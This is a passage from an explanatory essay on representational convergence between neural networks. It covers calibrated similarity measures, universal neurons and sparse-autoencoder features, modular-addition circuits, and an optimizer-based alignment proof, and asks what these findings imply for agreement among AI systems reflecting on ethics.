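Suppose 10% of scenes contain an umbrella, 20% contain rain, and 8% contain both. If the two were unrelated, 2% of scenes would contain both. The actual rate is 4 times that, so the PMI is log 4, or about 1.39.

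The argument is about contrastive learners, which learn by telling apart two kinds of pairs. In one kind, the two observations come from nearby moments. In the other, someone has drawn them independently at random. The learner encodes each observation as a vector and uses the inner product of the two vectors to judge which kind of pair it has. The argument then has three steps:

1. The best possible judgment is the logarithm of the odds that the pair came from nearby moments. By Bayes' rule, these odds are P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b)) multiplied by a constant that depends on how common each kind of pair is.
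2. A learner that reaches this optimum must therefore have encodings f(a) and f(b) whose inner product equals PMI(a, b) plus a constant. This fixes its whole table of similarities.
3. Suppose that every event in the world produces exactly one image, and every image comes from exactly one event. Two images then occur together exactly as often as the two events behind them, so they have the same PMI. If the same is true of sentences, a learner that sees only images and a learner that sees only sentences end up with the same table, up to a constant.

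Huh and colleagues ran a small check on real data using colours. They counted how often pairs of colours appear within four pixels of each other in a set of small photographs, and arranged the colours by PMI. The arrangement roughly matched the one they got from language models' encodings of 20 colour words, and both resembled how people perceive colours.

The weakest part of the argument is the one-to-one condition in step 3, known as bijectivity. A photograph doesn't show what is behind the camera, and many different scenes fit the same short sentence. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof strictly holds only if neither images nor text lose any information. One of their reviewers asked how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Moral claims are much more like that sentence than like the colour red. A film of a farm can show how the animals live and die, but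 it's hard to see how it could show whether raising them is wrong, except by showing people who think so.

The argument would not lead to moral truth even if the condition held, because the learners recover the statistics of what they observe. In ethics these are mostly statistics about what people write, such as how often "slavery" appears near "evil". Huh and colleagues accept a similar point about prejudice, since they expect larger models to exaggerate the biases in their data less but reflect them more accurately. Ten reflectors could converge perfectly in this sense and agree only because they had all learned the same human opinions.

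Huh and colleagues mention other pressures that make networks more alike but have little to do with reality. Researchers often want AI to think like people, so they may keep only the designs that do. Designs that run well on existing chips also get more attention, which the researcher Sara Hooker called the "hardware lottery". The hypothesis covers only general-purpose systems. A network that does one narrow job may do it best with a shortcut that no other network needs.

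### How chance produces similarity

Similarity measures rarely give a score of zero, even for two networks with nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, calculated the scores expected by chance and found that they often depend on the size of the networks.

If two networks each pick k nearest neighbours for an input independently and at random from the n − 1 other inputs, they will share a fraction k/(n − 1) of them on average. In the example with the dog and the truck, this is 2/4, or 0.5, which makes the score of 0.7 much less impressive. In the Wikipedia comparison, it is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, so 0.16 is far above the chance level for a single pair of layers.

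For CKA, the chance score grows with d/n, where d is the width of the representation, meaning how many numbers it contains, and n is the number of inputs. When vectors have many dimensions, almost any two unrelated ones are nearly at right angles, so their inner product is close to zero relative to their lengths. Each network's table then has large entries where an input is compared with itself and small ones everywhere else. Two such tables look alike even if the networks have nothing in common. Gröger and colleagues prove that this effect can also obscure real similarity. In one of their models, two representations have a true CKA of 0.25, but the measured CKA rises towards 1 as the networks get wider while the number of inputs stays fixed.

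Depth causes a second problem. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Comparing a 24-layer network with a 32-layer one produces 768 scores. The highest of 768 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 100, so larger networks, which usually have more layers, can appear more similar by chance alone.

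Larger networks are also usually more capable, so both problems make better networks look more alike, as the Platonic hypothesis predicts.

### The shuffling procedure

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues use null calibration. They compare the real score with the scores they get after destroying any true correspondence between the two networks:

1. Calculate the score in the usual way, including the search for the best pair of layers.
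2. Shuffle the inputs of the second network, so that the photograph of a dog might now go with the caption of a bridge. Use the same shuffle in every layer.
3. Calculate the score again, and again take the best pair of layers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times.
5. Put the real score and the shuffled scores in order and find the threshold τ that at most 5% of them exceed. With 500 shuffles there are 501 scores, and τ is the 476th from the bottom.
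6. Calculate the calibrated score as (s − τ)/(1 − τ), where s is the real score, and replace any negative result with 0.

A perfect score of 1 stays at 1, and a score no higher than the threshold becomes 0. Shuffling doesn't change the width or depth of either network, so the shuffled scores include all the similarity that width and depth produce by themselves. Repeating the search for the best layers in step 3 matters because otherwise the real score would still be inflated by having been selected as the highest of many.

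The example has only five inputs, so we can try every shuffle. If we swap the wolf and the car in network B, the score falls from 0.7 to 0.5. Of the 120 possible pairings, 24 score 0.7 or more, so a random pairing would do at least this well one time in five. The score of 0.7 is below the threshold of 0.9, so the calibrated score is 0, and we have no good evidence that the two networks represent animals and vehicles in the same way.

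The procedure assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, but moral cases may not be. Suppose a tester writes ten dilemmas and makes 50 versions of each. Any two networks that can tell a runaway trolley from a broken promise will group the versions the same way, and an ordinary shuffle breaks up these groups. To test for subtler agreement, the tester should shuffle only among versions of the same dilemma. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles of this kind when inputs come in groups.

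Calibration also addresses only one rival explanation, that the similarity is an accident of measurement. If two networks are alike because they learned from the same text or share an inductive bias, shuffling will destroy the similarity just as it would if they had both learned the truth. A high calibrated score is therefore evidence of a real similarity, but it doesn't identify the cause.

### What remains after the correction

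Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of images and captions with 204 pairs of networks. They measured how strongly each similarity score correlated with the language model's ability, before and after calibration. A correlation of 1 means that similarity rises in a perfect straight line with the model's rank, and 0 means no such trend.

| Score | What it compares | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
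| Linear CKA | All pairs of inputs | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | All pairs, with a formula that corrects for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | How well one set of points can be rotated onto the other (fewer networks) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | The 10 closest inputs | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | The 100 closest inputs | 0.79 | 0.79 |

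The trend in the first three scores shrinks a lot, while the trend in shared neighbours hardly changes. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are close together, but not on the overall layout. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about relations between things. They find the same pattern when comparing language models with video networks.

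The networks still have some overall layout in common, since all 204 pairs were more similar than chance by both kinds of score. But the increase in overall similarity as models improved mostly disappeared, although a correlation of 0.45 remained for linear CKA.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) offers an explanation for why neighbours match better across networks than distances do. It models the encoding of an input as a sum of a few attributes, such as "animal", "furry" and "pet", each with its own direction and weight. Good networks agree on which attributes a dog has, because that is a fact about dogs, so inputs that share many attributes end up close together in all of them. The weight of each attribute depends on the network's data and training, so the exact distances differ.

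In this model, wider networks also have more room to keep their attributes separate, which makes their representations genuinely more similar. Bangachev and colleagues therefore doubt that calculations with random numbers explain the whole effect of width. If they are right, calibration may remove some real similarity between networks. The raw scores would still be unreliable, because a tester couldn't tell how much of the increase was real.

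Language models and other text networks have also been found to agree more about common words than about rare ones. Their disagreement about a word is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of how often it occurs, just as the error in an average shrinks with more data. So a high similarity score on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to similarity on unusual ones. A tester who cares about strange moral cases, such as duties to digital minds, would have to measure similarity on those cases directly.

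### Is the shared structure only local?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) accepts the correction but disputes the conclusion that only local structure converges. It points out that CKA covers all the inputs and depends on the exact sizes of their similarities, while the nearest-neighbour score covers only close inputs and depends only on which ones are neighbours. Either difference could explain why the trend survives for one score and fades for the other.

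To separate them, You and colleagues needed a score that covers all the inputs but ignores exact distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs, directly or through other inputs. A tree for n inputs has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of those links that appear in both networks' trees.

They calculated this for 204 pairs of image and language networks and calibrated it with 500 shuffles per pair. Every pair scored above chance, and scores generally rose with network size, much as the shared-neighbour scores did. The two measures ranked the pairs in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

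They then made both scores stricter, so that a shared neighbour or link counted fully only if the two networks also agreed on its length. If one network's distance is 10% longer than the other's (after adjusting for overall scale), the link counts for 0.91 under the mildest rule, 0.39 under the next, and almost nothing under the third. The table shows the average share of the original calibrated score that remained.

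| Rule for distances | Shared neighbours | Shared tree links |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore distances | 100% | 100% |
| Mild | 86% | 83% |
| Stricter | 39% | 35% |
| Stricter still | 6% | 5% |

A stricter rule is bound to lower the scores, so the drop alone is weak evidence. The link between network size and similarity also weakened, which is better evidence. For the trees, the average rank correlation between similarity and the image network's size fell from 0.89 when distances didn't count to −0.17 under the strictest rule. For shared neighbours, it fell from 0.76 to 0.36.

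The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both find that as networks improve, they become more similar in which inputs they group together, but that they are much less similar in the exact distances between inputs. In their paper, You and colleagues don't claim that the trend in CKA remains after calibration. The two groups disagree about whether the relationships that do remain are only local.

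You et al. are right that the earlier comparison mixed up two differences, but a minimum spanning tree may capture less global structure than it seems to. It always links each input to its single nearest neighbour, and one link can do this for at most two inputs, so at least half of the tree's links are between nearest neighbours. In the example with five inputs, network A's tree runs dog–cat–wolf–truck–car and network B's runs wolf–dog–cat–car–truck. They share two of their four links, dog–cat and truck–car, and both are between close neighbours. The networks disagree on the only large-scale question in the example, which is where the animals connect to the vehicles. That link is wolf–truck in A and cat–car in B.

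You et al. acknowledge that individual links may join nearby inputs, but say that the tree is global because it has to connect all of them. This is a fair description of the tree, but the correlation of 0.968 is also what we would expect if the two scores largely measured the same thing. A more convincing test would count only the links that bridge separate clusters.

The finding that both groups support is probably the more important one for a tester. People often argue about ethics by analogy, for example by asking whether killing a farm animal painlessly is more like killing a person or picking a plant. If reflectors agree on which cases are close together, they may find the same analogies natural, which could steer them towards the same verdicts whether or not the analogies are good. This is speculative, since the measurements used images and captions, and networks with similar representations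 can still reason from them differently.

### What the representations are about

All these scores compare arrangements. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that an arrangement doesn't determine what a representation is about, so similar arrangements can't establish that networks have found the structure of reality. They rely on a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose something in the brain becomes active whenever a person sees a dog, but also when the person sees a horse in bad light. Intuitively, it represents dogs, and the person has mistaken the horse for a dog. But if it represents whatever makes it active, then it represents "a dog, or a horse in bad light", and the person has made no mistake.

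The same difficulty arises in ethics. Ten reflectors might all have a group of neurons that responds strongly to cruelty, fraud and betrayal, and weakly to kindness. Those neurons might represent wrongness, what most people call wrong, or what makes writers angry. These three go together so often in human text that the networks could arrange their inputs in the same way whichever one the neurons represent, and every similarity score would be the same. The three differ only where most people are mistaken about ethics, and those are the cases in which we would most want a reflector's help.

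Huh and colleagues could reply that their claim is about a shared statistical model, which doesn't require any theory of meaning. Landau and Keren accept that the hypothesis can be read this way, and their objection does not refute that more modest version. They also cite the work of Gröger and colleagues as a sign that the problem has practical consequences, but the connection is weaker than they suggest. Shuffling can show that two networks are more alike than chance, whereas Fodor's problem would remain even if the networks were perfectly alike.

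Some philosophers hold that what a state represents depends on its function, meaning what the system uses it for. Older versions of this view derived functions from evolution, which would exclude neural networks. Landau and Keren prefer the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version, in which a state can also get its function from learning, if it reliably helps the system succeed. This version may not support the view that networks represent moral truth, though. In pretraining, success means predicting what people wrote, so the neurons in the example would seem to represent what people call wrong. Post-training changes what counts as success, but it usually rewards answers that developers or human raters approve of, which isn't the same as rewarding true ones.

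Landau and Keren recommend studying how a network uses its representations. A researcher would have to examine individual features and circuits to find which ones carry the information, which other parts of the network use it, and how it contributes to the network's successes and failures.

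## Reading the evidence for shared features and circuits

Two networks can arrange their inputs in the same way and still compute their answers differently. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute, therefore compare the parts inside them. The smallest part is the neuron, whose response to an input is called its activation. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, such as "this text is in French", and many neurons may contribute to it. A circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them, which together carry out a step of the computation.

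Universality is the claim that separately trained networks learn the same features and circuits. If it holds for the parts that produce moral verdicts, ten AI systems reflecting on their values might agree because they all learned the same features and circuits.

In 2015, Li and colleagues found that image networks learn the same subspaces but not the same basis vectors, according to *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024). Similarly, two people can describe positions on the same map with no axes in common, if one measures distances north and east and the other measures northeast and northwest.

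In 2020, Olah and colleagues made universality a central claim of their research programme. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) reports that Olah's group had found detectors for curves and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture in the early layers of many image networks, and that similar circuits produce them. But such detectors are useful for almost any photograph, and researchers notice familiar-looking features more easily than strange ones. Later tests counted matches systematically.

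### Matching single neurons

Gurnee and colleagues compared five versions of GPT-2, an early language model. The five had the same architecture and training data but different random seeds, the numbers that determine random choices such as the starting weights. The researchers ran 100 million word fragments through each version and scored every neuron in one of them as follows:

1. Correlate the neuron's activations with those of every neuron in another version, and keep the highest correlation.
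2. Do the same with random mixtures of the other version's neurons, and keep the highest correlation again.
3. Subtract the second number from the first, and average the result over the other four versions.

A neuron counts as universal if its final score is above 0.5. For example, a hypothetical neuron with an average best match of 0.8 among real neurons and 0.25 among mixtures scores 0.55, so it counts as universal. The mixtures serve as a baseline, much like the shuffled scores in null calibration.

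In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, or about 1.3%, passed the threshold of 0.5. The figure was 4.2% for the small GPT-2 and 1.3% for Pythia-160M, another language model. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold has no principled basis. They deliberately chose the most favourable conditions for finding matches, so networks that also differ in architecture or data will probably share even fewer neurons.

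*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that the few universal neurons appear early and that over 80% of them remain universal at later stages. Switching them off made the models' predictions significantly worse, so they matter more than their number suggests. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found similarity on a larger scale. Four small language models trained in the same setting had very similar overall structure, along with some differences that the researchers could not explain.

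Some of the universal neurons in GPT-2 respond to things in the world, such as medical topics or places in Canada. Others respond to how far into the text a word is, and over a hundred respond to the marker that opens a text. Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that switch off attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one word to another. These neurons exist because of how transformers process text and don't correspond to anything outside the model, so a part can be universal and still be evidence only about the learner.

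### Features from sparse autoencoders

Single neurons are hard to compare because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the first network's activations. It converts each list of activations into a much longer list in which nearly all entries are zero, then approximately reconstructs the original activations from the few nonzero entries. Each entry in the long list stands for one feature, ideally one that a person can describe, such as "adverbs of frequency".

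This only helps if the autoencoder gives the same features each time it is trained. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same language model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the autoencoder's random seed. They then matched the two autoencoders' features one-to-one to maximize the average similarity. Each feature has one direction for detecting it and another for reconstructing activations. A matched pair counted as shared only if the two detecting directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the two reconstructing directions did too (1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle).

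The autoencoders shared only 42% of their features on Pythia-160M and 30% on the much larger Llama 3 8B. Among nine autoencoders on Pythia-160M, about 35% of each one's features appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret, so they weren't all noise. Autoencoders of an older type shared more of their features, and earlier studies that used this type on GPT-2 had found over 90% of features shared. So the amount of agreement depends partly on the type of autoencoder the researcher uses.

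Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues give a more hopeful interpretation in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They found that the features that reappear across seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface details of the text. Together, though, they cover a subspace that reappears across seeds, and each autoencoder divides it differently. This resembles Li and colleagues' finding that whole networks share a space but use different axes to describe it.

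These results matter when comparing two reflectors. Suppose a tester trains an autoencoder on each and finds that 35% of their features match. Two autoencoders trained on the same reflector might match no better, so this figure alone doesn't show a large difference between the reflectors. The tester should first measure the match rate between autoencoders trained on the same reflector and use it as the standard for comparison.

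Autoencoders can also create a match between features. Another team had paired features from different layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, using a public collection of autoencoders called Gemma Scope. Paulo and Belrose then learned from the collection's developers that every autoencoder in it had started from the same random seed. They think the team's success probably depended on this, since features that start out alike may stay alike.

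### One task, several algorithms

To compare circuits, researchers must first work out what each network is doing, so they mostly study small networks trained on tasks that people fully understand. One popular task is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add on a clock with 59 hours. The networks they compared got every test sum right, but did so by different methods. The two most common ones begin by placing the numbers around a circle. On an ordinary clock face they would work like this:

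- **The Clock method** adds angles. The number 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°, which makes 390°, or one full turn plus 30°. The number at 30° is 1.
- **The Pizza method** finds the point halfway between the two numbers. If the numbers add up to 1, that point always lies on the line through the centre at 15°, so the line gives the answer.

The Pizza method fails when the numbers are opposite each other, like 1 and 7, because the halfway point is then the centre of the clock, which lies on every line. This weakness shows up in the scores that the two methods give to a possible answer c for the sum of a and b:

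Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, 30° on an ordinary clock. The correct answer always gets a Clock score of 1. Its Pizza score is 0.97 for 0 + 1 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, because 10 and 3 are far apart. Researchers can tell the methods apart by checking whether a network's confidence depends on the distance between the inputs. Networks that use the Pizza method compensate for these low scores by combining several circles with the numbers in different orders.

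The inductive bias here came from the architecture, which largely determined the method. Networks with ordinary attention used the Clock, and networks with attention fixed at a constant value used the Pizza. As Zhong and colleagues gradually increased the strength of attention, the networks switched fairly abruptly from Pizza to Clock. Their explanation is that the Clock requires multiplying the two inputs, which attention makes easy, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which the other layers can easily compute.

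Many networks used neither method in a clear form. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer networks and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles. Yet *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies of this task, and cites the study by Zhong and colleagues as one of them. Some of the remaining networks may have come close to a circle, but this description still overstates how alike the networks were.

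Chughtai and colleagues studied a wider family of tasks, including one where the network must work out the result of two shuffles of five objects in a row. A matrix, or table of numbers, can represent each shuffle, so that multiplying the matrices for two shuffles gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. Several sets of matrices work, some with larger matrices than others. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that all their networks used this general method, but in 50 runs with different seeds, the networks varied in which sets they learned and how many, most often two. Sets with smaller matrices were more common, but not reliably so.

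Chughtai and colleagues call this evidence for weak universality, meaning that networks draw on a common family of circuits, and against strong universality, meaning that they all learn the same ones. But the common family is also in dispute. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) repeated the setup and found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in the simplest case. It instead explains the networks using cosets, which are sets of shuffles that have something in common, such as where one object ends up. Since two research groups described different algorithms in the same kind of network, a report that two networks share a circuit may partly reflect the researcher's interpretation.

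Different methods can turn out to be the same when described more abstractly. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza networks both use an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets us identify an answer from its remainders. To add 10 and 3 on a 12-hour clock, we can work out that the answer leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, and also when divided by 4. The only number from 0 to 11 that has both remainders is 1. In the networks, each neuron responds to a set of numbers that are close together on some circle, and the correct answer is where enough of these sets overlap. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also concludes that universality probably holds for modular addition, partly because the Pizza's pattern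 of activations is a flattened version of another pattern that such networks can learn.

Whether the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes. At the most abstract level, any two networks that add correctly are doing the same thing. McCracken and colleagues keep their claim from being empty by drawing a testable prediction from it. They predict that the number of different circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the size of the clock, and their experiments with different architectures and clock sizes confirmed this. The claim that two reflectors both "weigh the reasons on each side" would need a similar prediction before we could learn anything from it about how alike they are.

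Networks that used different algorithms to add gave the same sums, much as Perrin's different methods gave similar values for Avogadro's number. If reflectors reached the same verdict through different internal methods, it would be harder to attribute their agreement to one shared circuit. But training corrects wrong sums in a way it can't correct wrong moral verdicts, so two different methods of moral reasoning could still share a mistake.

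### One set of features for several model families

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent comparison of large language models. It trains one sparse autoencoder for four models from different developers, each with about a billion weights: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each model has its own translation into and out of a shared list of features. In half of the training steps, all four models together determine which 128 features are active for a piece of text, and in the other half, one randomly chosen model determines them for all four. Training also rewards the autoencoder for reconstructing one model's activations from another model's features.

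On average, the common list captured 96.6% as much of each model's activations as a separate autoencoder would. When 128 features were selected for each model separately, about 59 of them were the same in all four. The strength of these features also correlated across models, 1.8 times as highly as when the researchers trained separate autoencoders and matched their features afterwards.

Much of this similarity may come from the tool. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that selecting features jointly makes the models activate together "by construction", and that training directly encourages two of their three measures of sharing. But they say the similarity remains when features are selected for each model separately, and that training never directly rewarded features for having the same meaning in every model. They also froze the list of features and attached new models to it, including Qwen3.5-2B,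 which uses a different kind of attention in three of every four blocks. The list captured about 97% as much of Qwen's activations as an autoencoder trained only on that model.

This is good evidence that the models' activations fit a common vocabulary. It is weaker evidence that a researcher who hadn't trained for a match would find the same features in each model, because even the new models' translations were trained to fit the existing list. A tester could check how much of a match the method can produce on its own by applying it to a network with random weights or to randomly paired texts.

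*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that such methods often conflate. Translation means that we can convert one network's activations into another's. Concept consistency means that each feature in one network has a single counterpart in the other. For example, we can convert a colour from amounts of red, green and blue into hue, saturation and brightness without losing anything, but the amount of red has no single counterpart among those three. Dhimoila and colleagues found that training for either property does not reliably produce the other.

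They also point out that crosscoders, another popular tool for comparing models, sum the outputs of all the models' encoders into one common code. The tool's design makes this code shared, and each model's own encoder may fail to produce it alone. As a check that does not rely on the training objective, they showed people the images that most strongly activate a feature in one network and asked them to pick the matching feature in another. People did better on features that scored high on the researchers' measure of alignment.

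Even when a feature has the same meaning in two models, they may use it differently. Ognev and colleagues scored how closely each shared feature was tied to particular inputs and outputs, and the scores correlated only moderately between models, at 0.52 for inputs and 0.48 for outputs. They also searched for more abstract features and found a few that all four models share, including ones for the positive and negative ends of an evaluative scale. These evaluative features are the closest this work comes to ethics, but shared features, like similar representations, don't guarantee similar verdicts.

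### What each study varied

Gurnee and colleagues note that any claim of universality is relative to what a study changes. The table lists this for the main studies.

| Study | What varied | What stayed fixed | What was shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | Random seed | Architecture, data | About 1–4% of neurons |
| *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* | Training run, stage of training | Architecture, task | A small set of neurons that affect predictions |
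| *Embryology of a Language Model* | Random seed | Training setting | Large-scale structure |
| Paulo and Belrose | Seed of the autoencoder | The language model, data and data order | 30–42% of features in the main tests |
| Chughtai and colleagues | Seed, two architectures, seven related tasks | General training method | A family of circuits, but not the specific ones |
| Zhong and colleagues | Seed, attention strength, width, depth | Task, training data | Correct answers, but not the algorithm |
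| McCracken and colleagues | Seed, architecture, depth, clock size | Kind of task | An abstract algorithm |
| Ognev and colleagues | Developer, and with it data and design details | Approximate size, text used for the comparison | Many features, used only partly alike |

A study that varies only the random seed can't show whether a shared feature comes from the world or from the learner. Suppose all five versions of GPT-2 had a neuron for cruelty. Cruelty might be an important category in the world, people might write about it often, or transformers might tend to give such topics their own neuron. Because the five versions share the same world, text and architecture, each explanation predicts the neuron in all of them. Training a hundred more versions with different seeds would not show which explanation is right.

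Seed studies are more informative when they fail to find a match. If a feature appears in only one of five networks trained identically except for the random seed, its presence depends on chance in training, and we have little reason to think it reflects either the world or a bias common to all deep networks.

The comparison of four model families cannot show which differences in data, architecture or training the common features survived, because the developers differ in all three. All four models are also transformers trained largely on human text. None of the studies in the table trained language models of the same architecture on very different bodies of text. Doing so would show how far the models' common features depend on what people have written.

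## Finding what architecture and optimization contribute

Researchers can separate the effects of data, architecture and training more easily in simpler networks, where they can change one thing at a time or even prove what training will do. One such proof shows that the optimizer alone can give different networks the same internal representation. The proof doesn't explain why networks would give the same answers, so we also have to look at how they behave on unfamiliar inputs.

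### A proof that the optimizer can align networks

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, study deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. These networks can compute only very simple functions, but their training resembles that of real networks, and the equations describing it can be solved exactly. Ziyin and Chuang call two representations perfectly aligned if one is a rotated or mirrored copy of the other, apart from overall size.

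The smallest interesting case has two layers and inputs made of two numbers, x = (x₁, x₂). The network's task is to reproduce its input, but each training label also contains some random noise ε, so y = x + ε. All the inputs and noise terms are independent, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Consider these weights for the two layers:

W₁ = diag(1, t) and W₂ = diag(1, 1/t)

The first layer multiplies x₂ by t, and the second layer divides the result by t. For any nonzero t, the output is therefore x, which is the best possible prediction because the noise is unpredictable. But the hidden encoding between the layers is (x₁, t·x₂), which depends on t.

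With the inputs (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 1), setting t = 1 makes (0, 1) the closest input to (0, 0), at a distance of 1. Setting t = 10 increases that distance to 10, so (3, 0) becomes the closest. The two networks give identical outputs for every input but differ in which inputs are alike.

Ordinary gradient descent on the average loss has no reason to prefer one value of t, because the loss is the same for all of them. Stochastic gradient descent does have a reason. Its steps have a finite size, and the noise in each small batch of examples keeps pushing the weights around even at a perfect solution. To a first approximation, this has the same effect as adding a penalty to the loss:

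effective loss = average loss + c × η × E‖∇ℓ‖²

Here η is the step size, c is a positive constant, and E‖∇ℓ‖² is the average squared length of the gradient for a single example. In the two-layer network, the error at a perfect solution is just the noise, so we can calculate the penalty directly:

- The gradient for the second layer has a squared length of 4‖ε‖²‖W₁x‖², which averages 8(1 + t²).
- The gradient for the first layer has a squared length of 4‖W₂ᵀε‖²‖x‖², which averages 8(1 + 1/t²).

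The sum is 8(2 + t² + 1/t²). It equals 32 at t = 1, 50 at t = 2, and about 816 at t = 10. The penalty therefore selects t = 1 (or its mirror image, t = −1) from infinitely many equally accurate networks.

The same holds for solutions that are not diagonal. Every perfect solution has the form W₁ = T and W₂ = T⁻¹ for some invertible matrix T. If T stretches space by factors s₁ and s₂ in two perpendicular directions, the penalty is 8(s₁² + 1/s₁² + s₂² + 1/s₂²). A positive number plus its inverse is at least 2, and equals 2 only when the number is 1, so the minimum is again 32. Networks reach this minimum only if s₁ and s₂ are both 1, which makes T a rotation or a reflection. So every network that minimizes the penalty is aligned, although almost all perfect solutions are not.

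The full theorem covers networks with any number of layers, as long as they are wide enough to compute the target function. It also places each network inside a larger one, represented by fixed matrices before and after the trainable layers, and lets each network see its own transformed version of the inputs. The proof goes like this:

1. Reaching the lowest loss fixes the product of all the trainable layers, but not the individual layers. Between any two of them, we can insert a matrix T and its inverse without changing the output.
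2. Inserting T makes the gradient larger in one layer and smaller in its neighbour, so the penalty has a single lowest point where the two balance.
3. At that point, the activations in a layer vary in the same pattern as the gradients that reach the layer.
4. The remaining errors are pure noise and have nothing to do with the input. This makes the fixed matrices and the transformations of the input cancel out of the equations. The representation then depends only on the target function, the original inputs and the noise, and all of these are the same for both networks.

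Every hidden layer of one network therefore matches every hidden layer of the other. This alignment comes from the inductive bias of the optimizer, not from any of the three causes that Huh and colleagues proposed for the Platonic hypothesis. Those causes don't apply because the networks learn only one task, and all perfect solutions compute the same function with the same capacity, so none computes a simpler function than another.

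### What breaks the alignment

The theorem has strict conditions, and Ziyin and Chuang describe six ways in which the match can fail.

| What changes | Why the networks no longer match |
|---|---|
| Weight decay, a penalty on large weights | It balances the sizes of the weights instead of the gradients |
| Gradient flow, an idealized training method with infinitely small steps | The gradient penalty disappears, so the result depends on the starting weights |
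| Transformed labels | The representation depends on what the network has to predict |
| Different data | Each network uses features of the input that the other never sees |
| Saddle points, where training stalls before reaching the minimum | The network has learned only part of the target function |
| The edge of stability, a limit on how steeply the loss can curve before training becomes unstable | The aligned solution may lie beyond that limit |

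The two-layer network shows how weight decay does this. Suppose one network is trained on the original inputs, and another on the same inputs with x₂ multiplied by 100. The gradient penalty would give both networks the encoding (x₁, x₂), up to a rotation. With weight decay, the second network's encoding is (x₁, 10x₂), so the two encodings differ in the same way as those at t = 1 and t = 10. Under gradient flow, the difference between the squares of the two weights that handle x₂ stays constant during training. If it starts at 0, the network ends at t = 1, but if it starts near −100, the network ends near t = 10.

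Some of these exceptions are normal practice. Developers commonly train large language models with weight decay and with optimizers such as Adam that adjust the step size for each weight. Ziyin and Chuang leave open how far the result extends to other optimizers. Their proof also concerns the lowest points of the effective loss, so it doesn't establish that training reaches those points.

Experiments suggest that something similar happens outside the theorem's conditions. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, trained pairs of six-layer networks on differently transformed images of handwritten digits. Every layer of one network became perfectly aligned with every layer of the other, even when the layers were not linear. They also compared two vision transformers, with 86 million and 300 million weights, and found a clear but imperfect match. So the optimizer may well contribute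 to the similarity between real networks, but nobody has measured how much.

The theorem covers only networks that compute the same function, which is a more basic limit for someone testing reflectors. It can explain why those networks are alike inside, but not why networks would give the same verdict when the data leave the verdict open.

The internal match could still affect verdicts through post-training. Suppose a developer adds a new output to each of the networks with t = 1 and t = 10, and trains it by gradient descent from zero on a single example, in which the input (1, 1) should give 1. The first network then predicts 0.5 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1). The second predicts about 0.01 for (1, 0) and 0.99 for (0, 1), because x₂ dominates its encoding. The networks' original outputs were identical, yet they generalize very differently from the same example. If the optimizer had made their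 internals match beforehand, they would have generalized in the same way, whether or not that way was correct.

### Where the preference for simple functions comes from

Networks tend to fit their training data with simple functions. This simplicity bias is the most studied explanation for the answers networks give when the data don't determine the answer. Many researchers have looked for its source in the implicit bias of gradient descent, which Vardi surveys. But several studies have found much of the same bias in networks whose weights were never adjusted by an optimizer.

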